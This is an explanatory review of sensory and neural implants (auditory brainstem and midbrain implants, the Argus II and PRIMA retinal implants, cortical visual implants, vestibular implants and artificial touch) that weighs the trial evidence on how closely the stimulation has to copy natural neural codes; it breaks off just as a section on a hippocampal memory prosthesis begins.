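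The main evidence for the skipped-processing explanation is the difference in time windows. A cochlear implant's pulses are just as artificial as a midbrain implant's, but they pass through every later stage of processing and its users have a normal window, so artificial pulses alone don't disrupt the brain's sense of timing. But the comparison includes only two midbrain patients, and the one with the much longer window had a shank that missed the central part of the colliculus, so either skipped processing or poor placement could have caused the difference. The penetrating auditory nerve implant from Stump and colleagues may help separate these two explanations because it leaves the cochlear nucleus in the circuit.

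Placement and damage probably explain much of the variation between users of the same device. They are a weaker explanation for why even people with many working electrodes often can't understand speech. Mixed cell types and skipped processing are more plausible reasons, but no experiment has yet shown which matters more.

### What the best users can do

The best result in Bennion and colleagues' series came from a 34-year-old man with NF2 who has a brainstem implant on each side. Surgeons placed the right one when he was 22, and he used it on and off for years while he could still hear with his left ear. After losing that hearing, he received the left implant and practised regularly. One month after activation, he scored 71% on sentences by sound alone, using both devices. Five months later, he scored 92% with both, 84% with the left alone and 63% with the right alone. Voices squealed at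 first but came to sound more normal to him.

One of the Verona adults with NF2 understood 90% of words and sentences, and the four most successful children understood all of them. In both studies, the testers read the material aloud, out of the listener's sight, instead of playing recordings. Live speech is usually easier to understand and less consistent than recordings, so these scores are not directly comparable with cochlear implant scores, but they are far too high to be the result of guessing.

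These people show that an implant can usefully drive a stage beyond the nerve. The bilateral user's right side is especially informative because surgeons had removed the tumour there 12 years earlier, so any severed nerve fibres would have died long before the test. The implant was almost certainly stimulating the nucleus itself, and he understood most of what he heard even though the signal was designed for the cochlea.

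His success doesn't show that the nucleus's processing is unnecessary, because the cells that the electrodes excite still act on one another and some of that processing may continue. All the later stages also remain available to learn the new signal. The midbrain trials have produced no comparable result, but they included few patients and at least two shanks were outside the target, so they can't show that the colliculus is too far along the auditory pathway for an implant to work as well.

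## Implants for sight in the retina and the visual cortex

The retina, the sheet of tissue at the back of the eye, does much more processing than the cochlea before sending signals to the brain. An implant that directly stimulates the retina's output cells therefore skips several layers of neurons, much as a brainstem implant skips part of the cochlear nucleus. Implants in the retina and the visual cortex have let some blind people find bright objects and recognise letters, but have not restored anything close to ordinary sight.

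### What the retina computes

Photoreceptors, the eye's equivalent of hair cells, detect light and pass signals to bipolar cells. Bipolar cells pass signals to ganglion cells, whose long fibres (axons) form the optic nerve. A human eye has roughly 100 million photoreceptors but only about a million ganglion cells, so the retina can't simply forward what each photoreceptor detects.

Many ganglion cells respond to contrast instead of brightness. An ON cell fires when the centre of its patch of the scene is brighter than the surroundings, and an OFF cell fires when the centre is darker. A crude version of the calculation is:

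ON response = centre − surround, or 0 if that is negative

OFF response = surround − centre, or 0 if that is negative

Suppose a wall has a brightness of 80 everywhere. Both cells give 0, because nothing stands out. Now suppose someone paints a dark spot with a brightness of 20 that just fills the centre. The OFF cell gives 60 and the ON cell still gives 0. (Real cells also respond to changes over time, and many fire a little even when nothing happens.)

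Ganglion cells come in more types than just ON and OFF. *Leveraging current steering and the biophysics of spike generation* puts the number of types at more than 20, each sending a different visual signal to the brain, and *Visual Prosthesis* cites a count of more than 32 in mice. Scientific American compares this to having 20 different views of the world at once.

The cell types are also mixed together on the surface of the retina. According to Cornell University's *Retina prosthesis*, a patent on a device that imitates the retina's code, the electrodes in use around 2010 were 10 to 100 times the size of a retinal cell. A pulse from one of them makes ON and OFF cells fire together. This signals that the same spot is both brighter and darker than its surroundings, a combination that no natural scene produces.

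### Argus II and the problem of stray axons

Argus II, made by the American company Second Sight, was the first retinal implant sold in the United States. It has 60 electrodes on the inner surface of the retina, next to the ganglion cells, and a camera on a pair of glasses supplies the image. Most users had retinitis pigmentosa, an inherited disease that destroys the photoreceptors.

Ho and colleagues (2015) reported three-year results for the 30 people in the main trial of the Argus II retinal implant. Nearly nine in ten of those tested located a white square on a screen better with the device on than off. With it on, about half were better at judging the direction of a moving bar, and only about a third did better on a test of fine detail.

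Researchers usually measure sharpness of sight in logMAR, the base-10 logarithm of the smallest detail a person can make out, in sixtieths of a degree. Normal vision (20/20) is 0, and higher scores are worse. A score of 1.0 is 20/200, a common threshold for legal blindness. The best published result with Argus II is 1.8, according to *Vision Restoration with the PRIMA System in Geographic Atrophy Due to AMD* (Holz, Le Mer and colleagues, 2025). At that score, the smallest detail a person can make out is just over a degree wide, about twice the width of the full moon.

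Large electrodes are one reason. Another is that ganglion cell axons run across the surface of the retina on their way to the optic nerve, so an electrode there also excites axons from cells farther away. The brain interprets the resulting spikes as coming from where those cells are. *Selective Activation of Retinal Ganglion Cell Subtypes Through Targeted Electrical Stimulation Parameters* cites clinical studies in which a single electrode made patients see a streak of light along the path of the axons instead of a dot.

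### How PRIMA works and what its trial found

PRIMA avoids the stray axons by sitting underneath the retina, where the photoreceptors used to be. It is for people with geographic atrophy, an advanced form of age-related macular degeneration that kills the photoreceptors at the centre of the retina and leaves a blind patch in the centre of vision. The implant is a chip 2 millimetres square and 30 micrometres thick, with 378 pixels that work like solar panels. Glasses with a camera project the image onto the chip in near-infrared light, which the remaining photoreceptors can't detect. Each pixel turns the light into an electrical pulse that stimulates the bipolar cells above it.

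PRIMA thus replaces the receptors, and the rest of the retina can still do some of its normal work. *Photovoltaic restoration of sight* (Lorach, 2015) reported that in rats with a similar implant, ganglion cells merged rapid flicker into a steady response and adapted to unchanging images, as they do in normal vision. But bipolar cells also come in ON and OFF types, and a pixel has no obvious way of driving one type without the other.

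Holz and colleagues gave the implant to 38 people at 17 sites in five European countries. Their average age was 79, and all had vision of 20/320 or worse in the treated eye. A year later, 32 were available for testing. Three had died, one had withdrawn and two couldn't attend.

Of those 32, 26 could read at least ten more letters on a standard eye chart than before surgery. When participants could choose whether to use the glasses, the average gain was 25.5 letters, or about five lines, and the largest was 59. Four preferred their natural vision and gained nothing. At six months, only 20 of 35 had gained at least ten letters, so practice or better settings probably helped.

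The glasses can magnify the image up to 12 times, and participants used the zoom as they liked during the test. Without magnification, the size of the chip's pixels limits acuity. One sixtieth of a degree covers about 4.8 micrometres of retina, so a pixel 100 micrometres wide spans about 21 sixtieths of a degree, which corresponds to a logMAR of 1.32, or 20/417. When the researchers tested participants without the camera or zoom, their average acuity was exactly this, so the electrical signal was about as sharp as the pixels allowed.

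But it was no sharper than these people's remaining sight outside the blind patch, which was also about 1.3. They gained letters by combining the implant with magnification. The best readers could read print equivalent to 20/42, which requires about tenfold magnification. The chip covers about 7 degrees of the visual field, so at that zoom it shows 0.7 degrees of the page, enough for four letters at most.

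The trial had no comparison group, so it's unclear how many of the 25.5 letters a person could have gained with a good electronic magnifier and no surgery. Holz and colleagues give a typical gain of 12 letters for other low-vision aids, but those don't necessarily offer the same zoom and contrast. PRIMA has an advantage over a magnifier because it enlarges only the centre of the view and leaves natural side vision as it was.

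Half of the 38 participants had at least one serious adverse event, and there were 26 events in all. The most common was raised pressure in the eye, with six cases. Three were holes in the macula, the central part of the retina, and one was a detached retina. The researchers attributed every event to the surgery or to the surgery and device together. Of the 21 events in the first two months, 20 cleared up within the next two months. The damaged area also grew faster in treated eyes, by 8.5 square millimetres in a year compared with 2.5 in the other eye, though natural sharpness of sight didn't change.

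In a survey, 27 of the 32 said they could read letters, numbers or words at home with the device, but a questionnaire about how poor sight affects daily life showed no improvement. The trial was too small to detect a modest change on that questionnaire, and the questions may not suit people with such poor vision. Still, the trial is good evidence only that the device helps people read a chart, not that it makes their lives easier.

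PRIMA's maker, Science Corp., announced in July 2026 that the device had received a CE mark, which allows sales in 30 European countries. The company described PRIMA as restoring "functional central vision" and said 84% of patients were reading with it. That figure is based on the 32 patients tested, 27 of whom could read, not on all 38 who received the implant. Science Corp. also funded the trial and analysed its data. American regulators have given PRIMA two designations that ease the path to market, but neither is an approval. *Science Corp raises $400m for its PRIMA vision implant* (Stan, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the company was still preparing its US launch.

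### Testing the retina's code in mice

Argus II and PRIMA both turn brighter parts of an image into stronger stimulation. In *Retinal prosthetic strategy with the capacity to restore normal vision*, Nirenberg and Pandarinath (2012) tested a device that also does the retina's calculations. Their system was a stage replacement, with software in place of the photoreceptors and the other retinal layers before the ganglion cells.

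The software, which they called the encoder, predicts how fast each ganglion cell would fire in a healthy eye. For cell m at time t, the prediction has the form:

λₘ(t) = Nₘ(Lₘ ∗ X)

X is the recent history of the image. Lₘ is a set of weights that describes which places and moments the cell responds to, and the star means multiplying X by those weights and summing the results. Nₘ is a curve that converts the sum into a firing rate. For a mouse cell, the weights covered a grid of 10 by 10 points and the previous 1.2 seconds. The researchers fitted the weights and the curve to recordings of healthy retinas responding to random patterns and natural scenes. The encoder then generated spikes at the predicted rates.

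They delivered those spikes in blind mice whose ganglion cells carried channelrhodopsin-2, a light-sensitive protein of the kind used in optical cochlear implants. A small projector turned each spike into a flash of light, which made the cell fire.

The researchers showed films of natural scenes to healthy retinas and recorded the spikes. They then showed the same films to blind retinas, either using the encoder to convert the film into flashes first or sending the film straight to the light-sensitive cells, which is the standard optogenetic method. Retina Today's *Researchers Decipher the Retina's Neural Code to Create Novel Prosthetic Device* explains that the stimulator was the same both times, so only the code differed. The encoder produced spikes that closely matched those of a healthy retina, while the standard method produced plenty of spikes but in the wrong patterns.

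The researchers next tested how much of an image could be recovered from those spikes. They showed a picture of a face for one second, and a computer searched for the 35-by-35-pixel image most likely to have caused the responses. They then measured the correlation between that image and the original, where 1 would mean a perfect copy and 0 no resemblance beyond chance.

| Source of the spikes | Correlation with the original face |
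|---|---|
| Encoder alone, with no living tissue | 0.897 |
| Blind retina with the encoder | 0.762 |
| Blind retina without the encoder | 0.159 |

Squaring these figures gives the share of the picture's variation that each reconstruction captured, which was 58% for the blind retina with the encoder and under 3% without it. The reconstructions used 9,800 ganglion cell responses.

This is the most direct evidence that the code matters as well as the number of pixels, but it is easy to overinterpret. The computer reconstructed the faces from recorded spikes, and nobody showed that a mouse had recognised one, although Retina Today reported that the mice could discern facial features. The computer also calculated its probabilities with the same kind of equations as the encoder, which gave the coded signal an advantage. That advantage was probably not decisive, since those equations had predicted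 a healthy retina's responses to new films, but it makes the gap between 0.762 and 0.159 hard to interpret as a difference in sight.

More importantly, the computer couldn't learn. Cornell University's patent states the assumption behind these tests, that the brain is built to interpret healthy retinal responses. The uncoded signal was therefore tested with a decoder that had not been trained on it. Cochlear implant users also start with an unfamiliar signal, and many of them come to understand speech. Golden (2019) simulated this for a retinal implant. With a decoder suited to healthy responses, the perceived image was much worse than normal, but re-optimising the decoder for the implant's signal brought the image much closer to healthy vision. A real brain may not learn as well, particularly in people who lose their sight in old age.

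The last experiment did involve a living brain. Blind mice with the full system followed moving images with their eyes. This tracking is largely a reflex, so it shows that a usable signal reached the circuits that control gaze, but it doesn't show that the mice saw detail.

### What has followed since 2012

The researchers then built encoders for monkey ganglion cells and tested them against recordings from monkey retinas. The same patent describes two hypothetical patients, a man whose sight improves from 20/200 to 20/50 and a woman whose sight improves from 20/800 to 20/40. Patents may include hypothetical cases, and no such patients have been reported.

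Nirenberg founded a company, Bionic Sight, to bring the approach to people. By its own account, its first four patients could detect light and motion in 2021, but that doesn't require the retina's code. The same year, according to Drug Discovery News' *Bionic eyes treatments for blindness target the retina and the brain*, researchers from another company, GenSight Biologics, reported partly restoring sight with optogenetics. In their published case, a blind man wearing special goggles could find and touch objects on a table. Nobody seems to have published the most important comparison, between the same stimulator with and without the code in the same person.

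Other groups want to copy the code with electrodes. This requires control over single cells, because neighbouring cells often need to do opposite things. *Leveraging current steering and the biophysics of spike generation* concludes that existing implants that stimulate ganglion cells cannot achieve this precision.

Laboratory methods come closer to replicating the retina's signals. *Precise control of neural activity using dynamically optimized electrical stimulation* describes a way to avoid pulsing many electrodes at once, since the combined effect is hard to predict from each electrode's effect alone. The method measures what each electrode does, then sends simple pulses in quick succession, each time choosing the one expected to improve the image most. The brain should combine these pulses because it responds more slowly than they arrive. In pieces of monkey and rat retina, this conveyed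 images better than matching current to brightness.

Copying the code would be harder in a living retina, because retinas reorganise severely after the photoreceptors die. *Visual Prosthesis* raises the possibility that this makes copying the code impossible. The spikes also need to suit the surviving cells, but once an eye is blind, it is too late to record how those cells responded to images. An implant would have to infer each cell's type and former role from its electrical activity.

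In Golden's simulation, images were substantially more accurate when the decoder used only ON cells and ignored OFF cells. Separating these two groups could therefore help, even without copying all 20 or more cell types. *Visual Prosthesis* cites laboratory work in which very rapid pulses preferentially activated one group or the other.

### Phosphenes in the visual cortex

Retinal implants can't help people who have lost their eyes or optic nerves. For them, researchers put electrodes on the visual cortex at the back of the brain. A pulse there produces a phosphene, a small spot of light that people have described as "like a star in the sky", according to *Playing the electric light orchestra*. The cortex contains a map of the visual field, so stimulating a particular place produces a spot in a predictable direction. The spot moves when the person moves their eyes.

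Brindley and Lewin electrically stimulated the visual cortex of a blind woman in 1968. Attempts to form a picture by using more electrodes, with each phosphene (a perceived spot of light) serving as a pixel, have mostly failed, although the early work seemed to imply that they would succeed. In *Dynamic Stimulation of Visual Cortex Produces Form Vision*, Beauchamp, Oswalt and colleagues (2020) stimulated five electrodes at once in one person, who saw two large spots instead of the expected five separate ones.

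Beauchamp and colleagues think that neighbouring phosphenes (perceived spots of light) interact and merge. *A virtual patient simulation modeling the neural and perceptual effects* points to a different cause. Its model left out electrical interactions and complex neural interactions, yet the simulated letters were still unreadable when all the electrodes fired at once. Perhaps people see the spots but fail to group them into a shape. Both explanations could be true, and a failure to group the spots is hard to reconcile, on its own, with the report of two spots instead of five.

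Many cells in the visual cortex respond only to edges at a particular angle, so a letter T excites cells tuned to vertical and horizontal lines. An electrode excites every cell nearby, whatever angle it responds to, much as stimulation in the retina drives ON and OFF cells together.

A healthy visual system can interpret patterns of dots without great difficulty. *Perceptual learning in a non-human primate model of artificial vision* reports training three sighted monkeys to recognise letters from patterns of dots shown to their eyes. Dots seen this way excite the cortex normally, through the retina, whereas phosphenes do not.

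### Tracing letters on the brain

A Z traced on someone's palm with one finger is easy to recognise, but a Z-shaped set of pins pressed in all at once feels like a vague touch. Beauchamp and colleagues applied this idea to the visual cortex by stimulating electrodes one after another along the path of a letter. Where the gaps between electrodes were too wide, they shared current between two electrodes to produce a phosphene, or perceived spot of light, in between. In one blind participant, one electrode produced a phosphene 13.3 degrees to the right of centre and its neighbour produced one at 5.4 degrees. Equal current to both produced one at 9.8 degrees.

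That participant had six electrodes in use and correctly named the pattern in 37 of 40 trials, choosing among four. With only two possible patterns, an upward and a downward line, the participant identified 26 of 30 at 86 a minute. A second blind person, with five electrodes, named the pattern in 14 of 15 trials, choosing among five. Neither needed training, and both could draw what they saw. Sighted patients with electrodes in place before epilepsy surgery could also recognise traced letters.

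The researchers suggest that tracing works because it engages the brain's motion circuits, but this doesn't fit the second blind participant very well. The hardware was so slow that each letter took about ten seconds, and the participant saw separate spots one after another rather than a moving line. They could apparently remember the spots and join them up, so part of the benefit may come simply from separating the phosphenes in time.

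The speed is also less remarkable because people can learn to read fixed patterns of phosphenes as a kind of visual braille. One user of a cortical implant recognised 30 such characters a minute in 1976, with 85% accuracy, and one Argus II user later managed 40 a minute with 89% accuracy. With tracing, the patterns looked like letters from the start, but choosing among four or five known patterns is much simpler than reading. Three of the researchers also had funding from Second Sight, which was developing a cortical implant.

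### Cortical trials in people

Using more and finer electrodes may make some of the original idea workable. The electrodes in the 2020 experiment sat on the surface of the brain and needed currents of thousandths of an amp. Electrodes that penetrate the cortex need only millionths, so each one affects fewer cells. *Modulating Brain Activity with Invasive Brain–Computer Interface* reports that Xing Chen's team implanted electrodes with 1,024 channels in the visual cortex of monkeys, and that the animals recognised letters made of several phosphenes at once.

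Fernández and colleagues (2021) then published results from a 57-year-old woman who had been blind for 16 years. She had 96 penetrating electrodes implanted for six months. When several were active at once, she could identify some letters and the boundaries of objects. These results come from only one person, but they show that simultaneous phosphenes can form a shape.

Other human work is harder to assess. Second Sight tested a 60-electrode surface implant called Orion in six blind people from 2018, and reported that most could locate a bright square better with it on. In 2022, a team led by the Illinois Institute of Technology implanted 400 electrodes in a blind man in Chicago. Neuralink's Blindsight received a Breakthrough Device designation in 2024, which speeds up review of a promising device but isn't evidence that anyone can see with it. Elon Musk, who founded the company, has claimed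 that Blindsight could eventually surpass natural vision, but no published results from people so far come near that. Pieter Roelfsema, who works on cortical implants, expects that useful ones will need many thousands of electrodes, according to Live Science's *Blind people could 'see' letters that scientists drew on their brains*.

### Which visual capacities return

People with implants most reliably regain the ability to notice a light or a bright object and tell roughly where it is. Some can also judge which way something moves. Many PRIMA users can recognise letters again, as can a few people with cortical electrodes, though the latter have done so only in short experiments with small sets of shapes. There is good evidence of reading words only for PRIMA, whose users read slowly through a small magnified window. No trial described here has shown that an implant lets a blind person recognise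 faces or take in a whole scene at a glance.

People with visual implants regain the ability to read letters first, for much the same reason that people with cochlear implants regain the ability to understand speech. Letters come from a small, familiar set and differ in coarse ways, so a reader can enlarge them, take them one at a time and guess the rest of a word from context. Faces are harder to recognize because they differ in many small details spread over the whole image, and zooming in on one part hides the others. Someone crossing a street also can't pause the scene to scan it. Both tasks require far more separate signals at once than current devices deliver, and the mouse experiment gives good reason to think those signals must also be closer to the retina's own.

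## Implants for balance and touch

With implants for balance and touch, researchers have tried different patterns of stimulation in the same people. Nobody seems to have done this with the retina's code in a retinal implant. The results only partly support the idea that a signal closer to the natural one restores more. A balance implant has to signal how the head is moving, but imitating the nerve's resting activity has added little so far. Lifelike touch signals often feel more natural than plain ones, but they don't always help people do more.

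### How the inner ear codes head rotation

Each inner ear has three semicircular canals, set at right angles to one another, so any rotation of the head moves the fluid in at least one of them. Hair cells detect the movement and drive the vestibular nerve. (The otolith organs, also in the inner ear, detect tilt and movement in a straight line.)

Nerve fibres from the canals fire steadily even when the head is still. Rotation in one direction raises the rate and rotation in the other lowers it. A simple version of the code is:

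r = r₀ + k × v

Here r₀ is the resting rate, v is how fast the head is turning towards that ear, and k is the fibre's sensitivity. Suppose r₀ is 100 spikes a second and k is 0.5. If someone turns to the right at 120 degrees a second, a fibre from the right ear speeds up to 160 spikes a second and its counterpart on the left slows to 40. At 240 degrees a second, the right fibre fires at 220, but the left one would have to fire at minus 20, so it stops, and only the right ear still signals the speed correctly.

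In the vestibulo-ocular reflex, the brainstem uses this signal to turn the eyes in the opposite direction to the head, which keeps the view steady. The reflex's gain is eye speed divided by head speed, and *Restoring vestibular function during natural self-motion* puts it at about 1.0 in healthy people. Vesper, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Vestibular Implantation*, cite an estimate that 1.8 million adults have severe loss of vestibular function in both ears. These adults tend to have poor balance, and the world may appear to blur or jump when they move, a symptom called oscillopsia.

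A camera can record the reflex, so researchers can measure part of what a balance implant restores without asking anyone what it feels like.

### Setting an artificial resting rate

A vestibular implant is a modified cochlear implant with electrodes in the canals and a motion sensor in place of the microphone. According to Vesper and colleagues, the device from Johns Hopkins University delivers 100 to 150 pulses a second to each canal when the head is still. The rate rises to at most 400 to 450 when the head turns towards the implanted ear and can fall to zero when it turns away. The current rises and falls too, whereas a group in Geneva and Maastricht keeps the pulse rate fixed and varies only the current.

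When a vestibular implant is switched on, someone who has had no balance signal for years starts receiving steady pulses, and the brainstem responds as if the head were turning. In Boutros, Schoo and colleagues' *Continuous vestibular implant stimulation partially restores eye-stabilizing reflexes*, four people's eyes repeatedly drifted and flicked back, but this wore off within 30 minutes. Their brains had evidently adapted to the steady pulse rate, and the implant could then signal movement by changing that rate.

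### How much of the eye reflex returns

*Artificial Balance* reported that, in an early test on three patients, the reflex averaged 79% of its strength in healthy volunteers. Vesper and colleagues describe a later experiment in which researchers reversed the motion sensor's signals, and the patients' eyes moved the wrong way. The implant's signal was therefore driving the reflex, and the researchers could choose the reflex's direction.

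Vermorken, van Boxel and colleagues (2026), in *Vestibulocochlear implant (VCI) modulation improves mid and high frequency vestibulo-ocular reflex (VOR)*, tested whether the resting signal matters. Nine people with an implant in one ear spent three four-day periods in hospital, each with a different kind of stimulation:

- constant pulses, at a current halfway between the weakest that had any effect and the strongest that was comfortable
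- pulses that rose and fell from that halfway level as the head moved
- pulses that started from the weakest effective current, so that they could rise much further but had almost no room to fall

The second kind is closest to the natural code. Some participants also briefly tried a version of it in which the current rose more steeply with head speed.

The researchers rotated participants in a chair and, in a separate test, jerked their heads quickly by a small angle. The table gives the median gain for movements towards the implanted ear in four people in the chair test and five in the head-jerk test. All of them had responded well to strong test pulses.

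| Test | Implant off | Constant pulses | Halfway resting level | Lowest resting level | Steeper version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair, one cycle a second | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.76 | not tested |
| Head jerk, horizontal canal | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Head jerk, anterior canal | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Head jerk, posterior canal | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.40 |

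Constant pulses did nothing useful, but pulses that tracked head movement restored much of the reflex. Lowering the resting level did no harm and may have helped, because it left more of the comfortable range of currents for signalling movement. The difference between the two resting levels was statistically significant only for the anterior canal.

No kind of stimulation significantly improved the reflex when the head turned away from the implant. In principle, the halfway level should help with these movements, because it gives the device a resting level to decrease from. This matters more with one implant than with two healthy ears, because no other ear covers that direction. One participant had a slight response with the halfway level and lost it with the lower one. On this evidence, the resting rate contributes very little when a device copies it, even though it is a prominent part of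 the natural code. But the groups were tiny, and four days may be too short for the brain to learn to use a decrease.

Three of the nine participants gained nothing from any kind of stimulation. The strongest comfortable pulse to the horizontal canal's nerve moved their eyes at only 1 to 8 degrees a second. All three had the same inherited disease, but one person who responded well had it too, so the disease can't be the whole explanation.

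Copying a different feature of the nerve may help more. Natural fibres respond more strongly to rapid changes in head movement than to slow ones, and most implants do not reproduce this. In *A prosthesis utilizing natural vestibular encoding strategies improves sensorimotor performance in monkeys*, Wiboonsaksakul, Roberts and colleagues (2022) report a benefit from natural coding. Timing is a known weakness of implants in people. Vermorken and colleagues saw the eyes start to move slightly late in most conditions, and they point out that an eye movement of the right size still leaves the view unsteady if it is badly timed.

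### Eye movements in the wrong direction

A vestibular implant can move the eyes at the right speed but in the wrong direction. *Vestibular assistance systems* reports that 24 of 27 electrodes in 12 patients moved the eyes. The movements lined up well with the posterior canal but less well with the lateral (horizontal) canal, probably because the lateral canal's nerve runs close to another canal's nerve and current spreads between them. Vesper and colleagues describe much larger errors in four patients at the University of Washington.

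Animals with these implants gradually correct the error, and the developers expect people to do the same. In the four users studied by Boutros and colleagues, the eye movements approximately matched the head's axis of rotation and remained stable over 350 to 812 days of continuous use. This stability is evidence that the implants' effect is durable, but not that the brain was correcting any remaining error.

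The reflex is useful only if it helps people see. In *Restoring Visual Acuity in Dynamic Conditions with a Vestibular Implant*, six patients walking with the implant on saw about as sharply as when they stood still. When the researchers reversed the sensor's signals, much of the benefit disappeared. Patients in both the Johns Hopkins and the Geneva-Maastricht trials have also reported less oscillopsia (the sense that the world is jumping), or none, with the device on. Measuring the reflex can't replace these reports, because the reflex's gain does not directly predict the severity of oscillopsia across patients with different balance disorders.

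### Posture, walking and hearing

*Posture, gait, quality of life, and hearing with a vestibular implant* (Chow, Ayiotis and colleagues, *New England Journal of Medicine*, 2021) reports the main trial of daily use. Eight people each received the Johns Hopkins device in one ear. They had lost their balance sense between 2 and 23 years earlier, seven of them because of drugs that damage the inner ear.

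| Test | Before | After six months | Median change per person (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance tasks, scored out of 36 | 17.5 | 21.0 | 5.5 better (0 to 10.0) |
| Standing with eyes closed, up to 30 seconds | 3.6 s | 8.3 s | 5.1 s longer (1.5 to 27.6) |
| Walking tasks, scored out of 24 | 12.5 | 22.5 | 10.5 better (1.5 to 12.0) |
| Timed Up and Go, a timed walking test | 11.0 s | 8.7 s | 2.3 s faster (−1.7 to 5.0) |
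| Walking speed | 1.03 m/s | 1.10 m/s | 0.13 m/s faster (−0.25 to 0.30) |

The improvement in the walking tasks is large, but the intervals for the last two tests extend well below zero, so those gains could easily be due to chance. The researchers tested everyone in a placebo mode that delivered only the constant resting pulses, and concluded that the improvements came from the motion signal. This is a useful control, but participants may have been able to tell which mode was on by how steady the world looked.

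The surgery often damages hearing, since the canals and the cochlea share the same fluid. In five of the eight participants, the quietest sound the implanted ear could detect rose by 3 to 16 dB. In the other three it rose by 74 to 104 dB, which removes most useful hearing. The first five could still use a telephone with that ear, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Implant Improves Balance, Movement and Quality of Life*. Vesper and colleagues report that all eight still felt they had benefited overall.

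In a 2024 follow-up, ten people with implants reported larger improvements in dizziness, disability and quality of life after six months than a comparison group without them. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Promising Results for Vestibular Implants in BVH* (2024) describes similar results up to six years after surgery. The university is enrolling participants in another registered study of the device, *Long Term Outcomes After Vestibular Implantation*. Charles Della Santina, who helped run these trials, founded the company that makes the implant, so independent results would be valuable.

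A group in Las Palmas reports that constant pulses can help. It stimulates the saccule, an otolith organ that in a healthy ear sends a continuous signal because of gravity. Five of its patients saw more clearly while moving and had less severe oscillopsia a month after they began using the device at home. Vesper and colleagues, who are developing a competing device, reasonably object that it is unclear how pulses with no information about motion or tilt could steady gaze. Chow and colleagues and Vermorken and colleagues both compared constant pulses with pulses that varied with head motion in the same people, and neither found a benefit from constant pulses. However, both stimulated the canals rather than the saccule.

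### Artificial touch through nerve and cortex

Someone who has lost a hand still has the nerves that served it, so electrodes in the remaining part of the arm can produce feelings in the missing hand. After a spinal cord injury, signals from the hand's nerves may not reach the brain, so researchers instead stimulate the somatosensory cortex, a strip of the brain that contains a map of the body's surface. A pulse at one point in this map can feel like pressure on a fingertip, though it can also feel like tingling or buzzing.

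Even a simple signal of this kind can be very useful. *A brain-computer interface that evokes tactile sensations improves robotic arm control* (Flesher et al., 2021) describes a man with tetraplegia who moved a robotic arm through electrodes in his motor cortex. He usually guided it by sight alone. The researchers then added a signal to his somatosensory cortex that grew stronger as the robotic hand pressed harder. Pittwire, the University of Pittsburgh's news service, reports that his median time to grasp and move an object fell by about half, from 20.9 to 10.2 seconds. However, he could presumably tell whether the touch signal was on, and one person's result may not generalise.

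A signal that varies only in strength can't convey the shape of an object, but the arrangement and order of pulses across several electrodes can convey simple shapes. *Advances in neuroprostheses* describes how Valle and colleagues (2025) used such patterns to make people feel edges, movement across the skin and shapes such as T, L, C and O. Beauchamp and colleagues had used a similar method to trace letters on the visual cortex. Recognising a few simple shapes is still far from exploring an unfamiliar object by hand.

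### Whether lifelike touch signals feel more natural

Biomimetic stimulation copies features of the neural activity that a natural touch would produce. When something presses on the skin and stays there, neurons in the somatosensory cortex respond strongly as contact begins and ends, but much less in between. A linear code instead tracks the pressure, so the stimulation stays strong until contact ends.

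In *Biomimetic stimulation patterns drive natural artificial touch percepts using intracortical microstimulation* (2025), Hobbs, Greenspon and colleagues compared linear and biomimetic signals in three men with spinal cord injuries. All three could still feel touch at the base of the thumb, so they could compare artificial touch with real touch, much as people with one normal ear can compare it with an implant. A small rod pressed on the skin for a second. The men then felt the two signals, in random order and adjusted to be equally intense, and chose the one that felt more like the rod.

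The simple biomimetic signal used one electrode, delivering 80 microamps for the first and last fifth of a second and 40 microamps in between. Of the 28 electrodes tested, the men preferred the biomimetic signal on nine and the linear one on three, with no statistically significant difference on the other 16. On the median electrode, they chose the biomimetic signal in 59% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing.

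A more elaborate version worked better. It used four neighbouring electrodes as contact began and ended, but only one, at a lower pulse rate, in between. Two of the men compared it with a linear signal on 16 groups of electrodes. They preferred it on 12 groups and never significantly preferred the linear signal. In the median group, they chose it in 71% of trials. It also delivered about 40% less electric charge.

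This is fairly good evidence that copying more of the natural pattern makes touch more lifelike. The men didn't know the purpose of the experiment, and their preferences stayed the same over several days, so the effect didn't depend on learning. But preferring one signal to another doesn't mean that either felt like real touch. The researchers also never compared the simple and elaborate versions directly, so it isn't clear which of the added features helped.

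Nerve stimulation gives similar results. *Biomimetic computer-to-brain communication enhancing naturalistic touch sensations via peripheral nerve stimulation* tested three people who had each lost a leg above the knee. Electrodes in the remaining part of a leg nerve produced sensations in the missing foot, and biomimetic stimulation patterns felt more natural than other patterns.

### Whether they help people do more

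Hobbs and colleagues measured only how touch felt, not whether the men could use a robotic arm better. They cite earlier work in which biomimetic stimulation of the cortex made people more sensitive to differences in force, especially with several electrodes. They also cite work in which biomimetic stimulation through nerve implants improved performance with a prosthesis.

Some tasks don't need a lifelike signal. *Comparison of linear frequency and amplitude modulation for intraneural sensory feedback* tested two simple codes, neither designed to be lifelike, in two people who had lost a hand. One code signalled grip force by the strength of the pulses and the other by their rate. With either code, both people could tell objects apart by shape and softness through a robotic hand. But only the strength code let them adjust their grip continuously, and during long stimulation the rate code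 soon stopped producing any sensation.

In 2018, Valle and colleagues compared naturalness and performance in people with a forearm amputation and electrodes in their nerves. A biomimetic code that varied the pulse rate felt more natural, but a plain code that varied pulse strength let participants judge more precisely how much force the prosthetic hand was applying. A hybrid that varied both felt natural and precise, and it improved participants' dexterity. Naturalness ratings are therefore a poor substitute for testing what someone can do with a signal. A designer who copied only the features that make touch feel real could leave out those a person needs to pick up an egg without breaking it.

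## The hippocampal memory prosthesis

The hippocampal memory prosthesis takes its input from neurons, whereas implants for hearing, sight, balance and touch start from something outside the brain, such as a sound or a turn of the head. It records spikes in one part of the hippocampus, calculates how the next part would normally respond, and stimulates that part to match. Theodore Berger and Dong Song of the University of Southern California developed it with Robert Hampson and Sam Deadwyler of Wake Forest University, and the group has tested it in rats, monkeys and people with epilepsy. Memory scores often improved, but the device worked in place of tissue that couldn't do its job only in brain slices and drugged rats. Most of the evidence is therefore about helping a hippocampus rather than replacing part of one.

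### From CA3 to CA1

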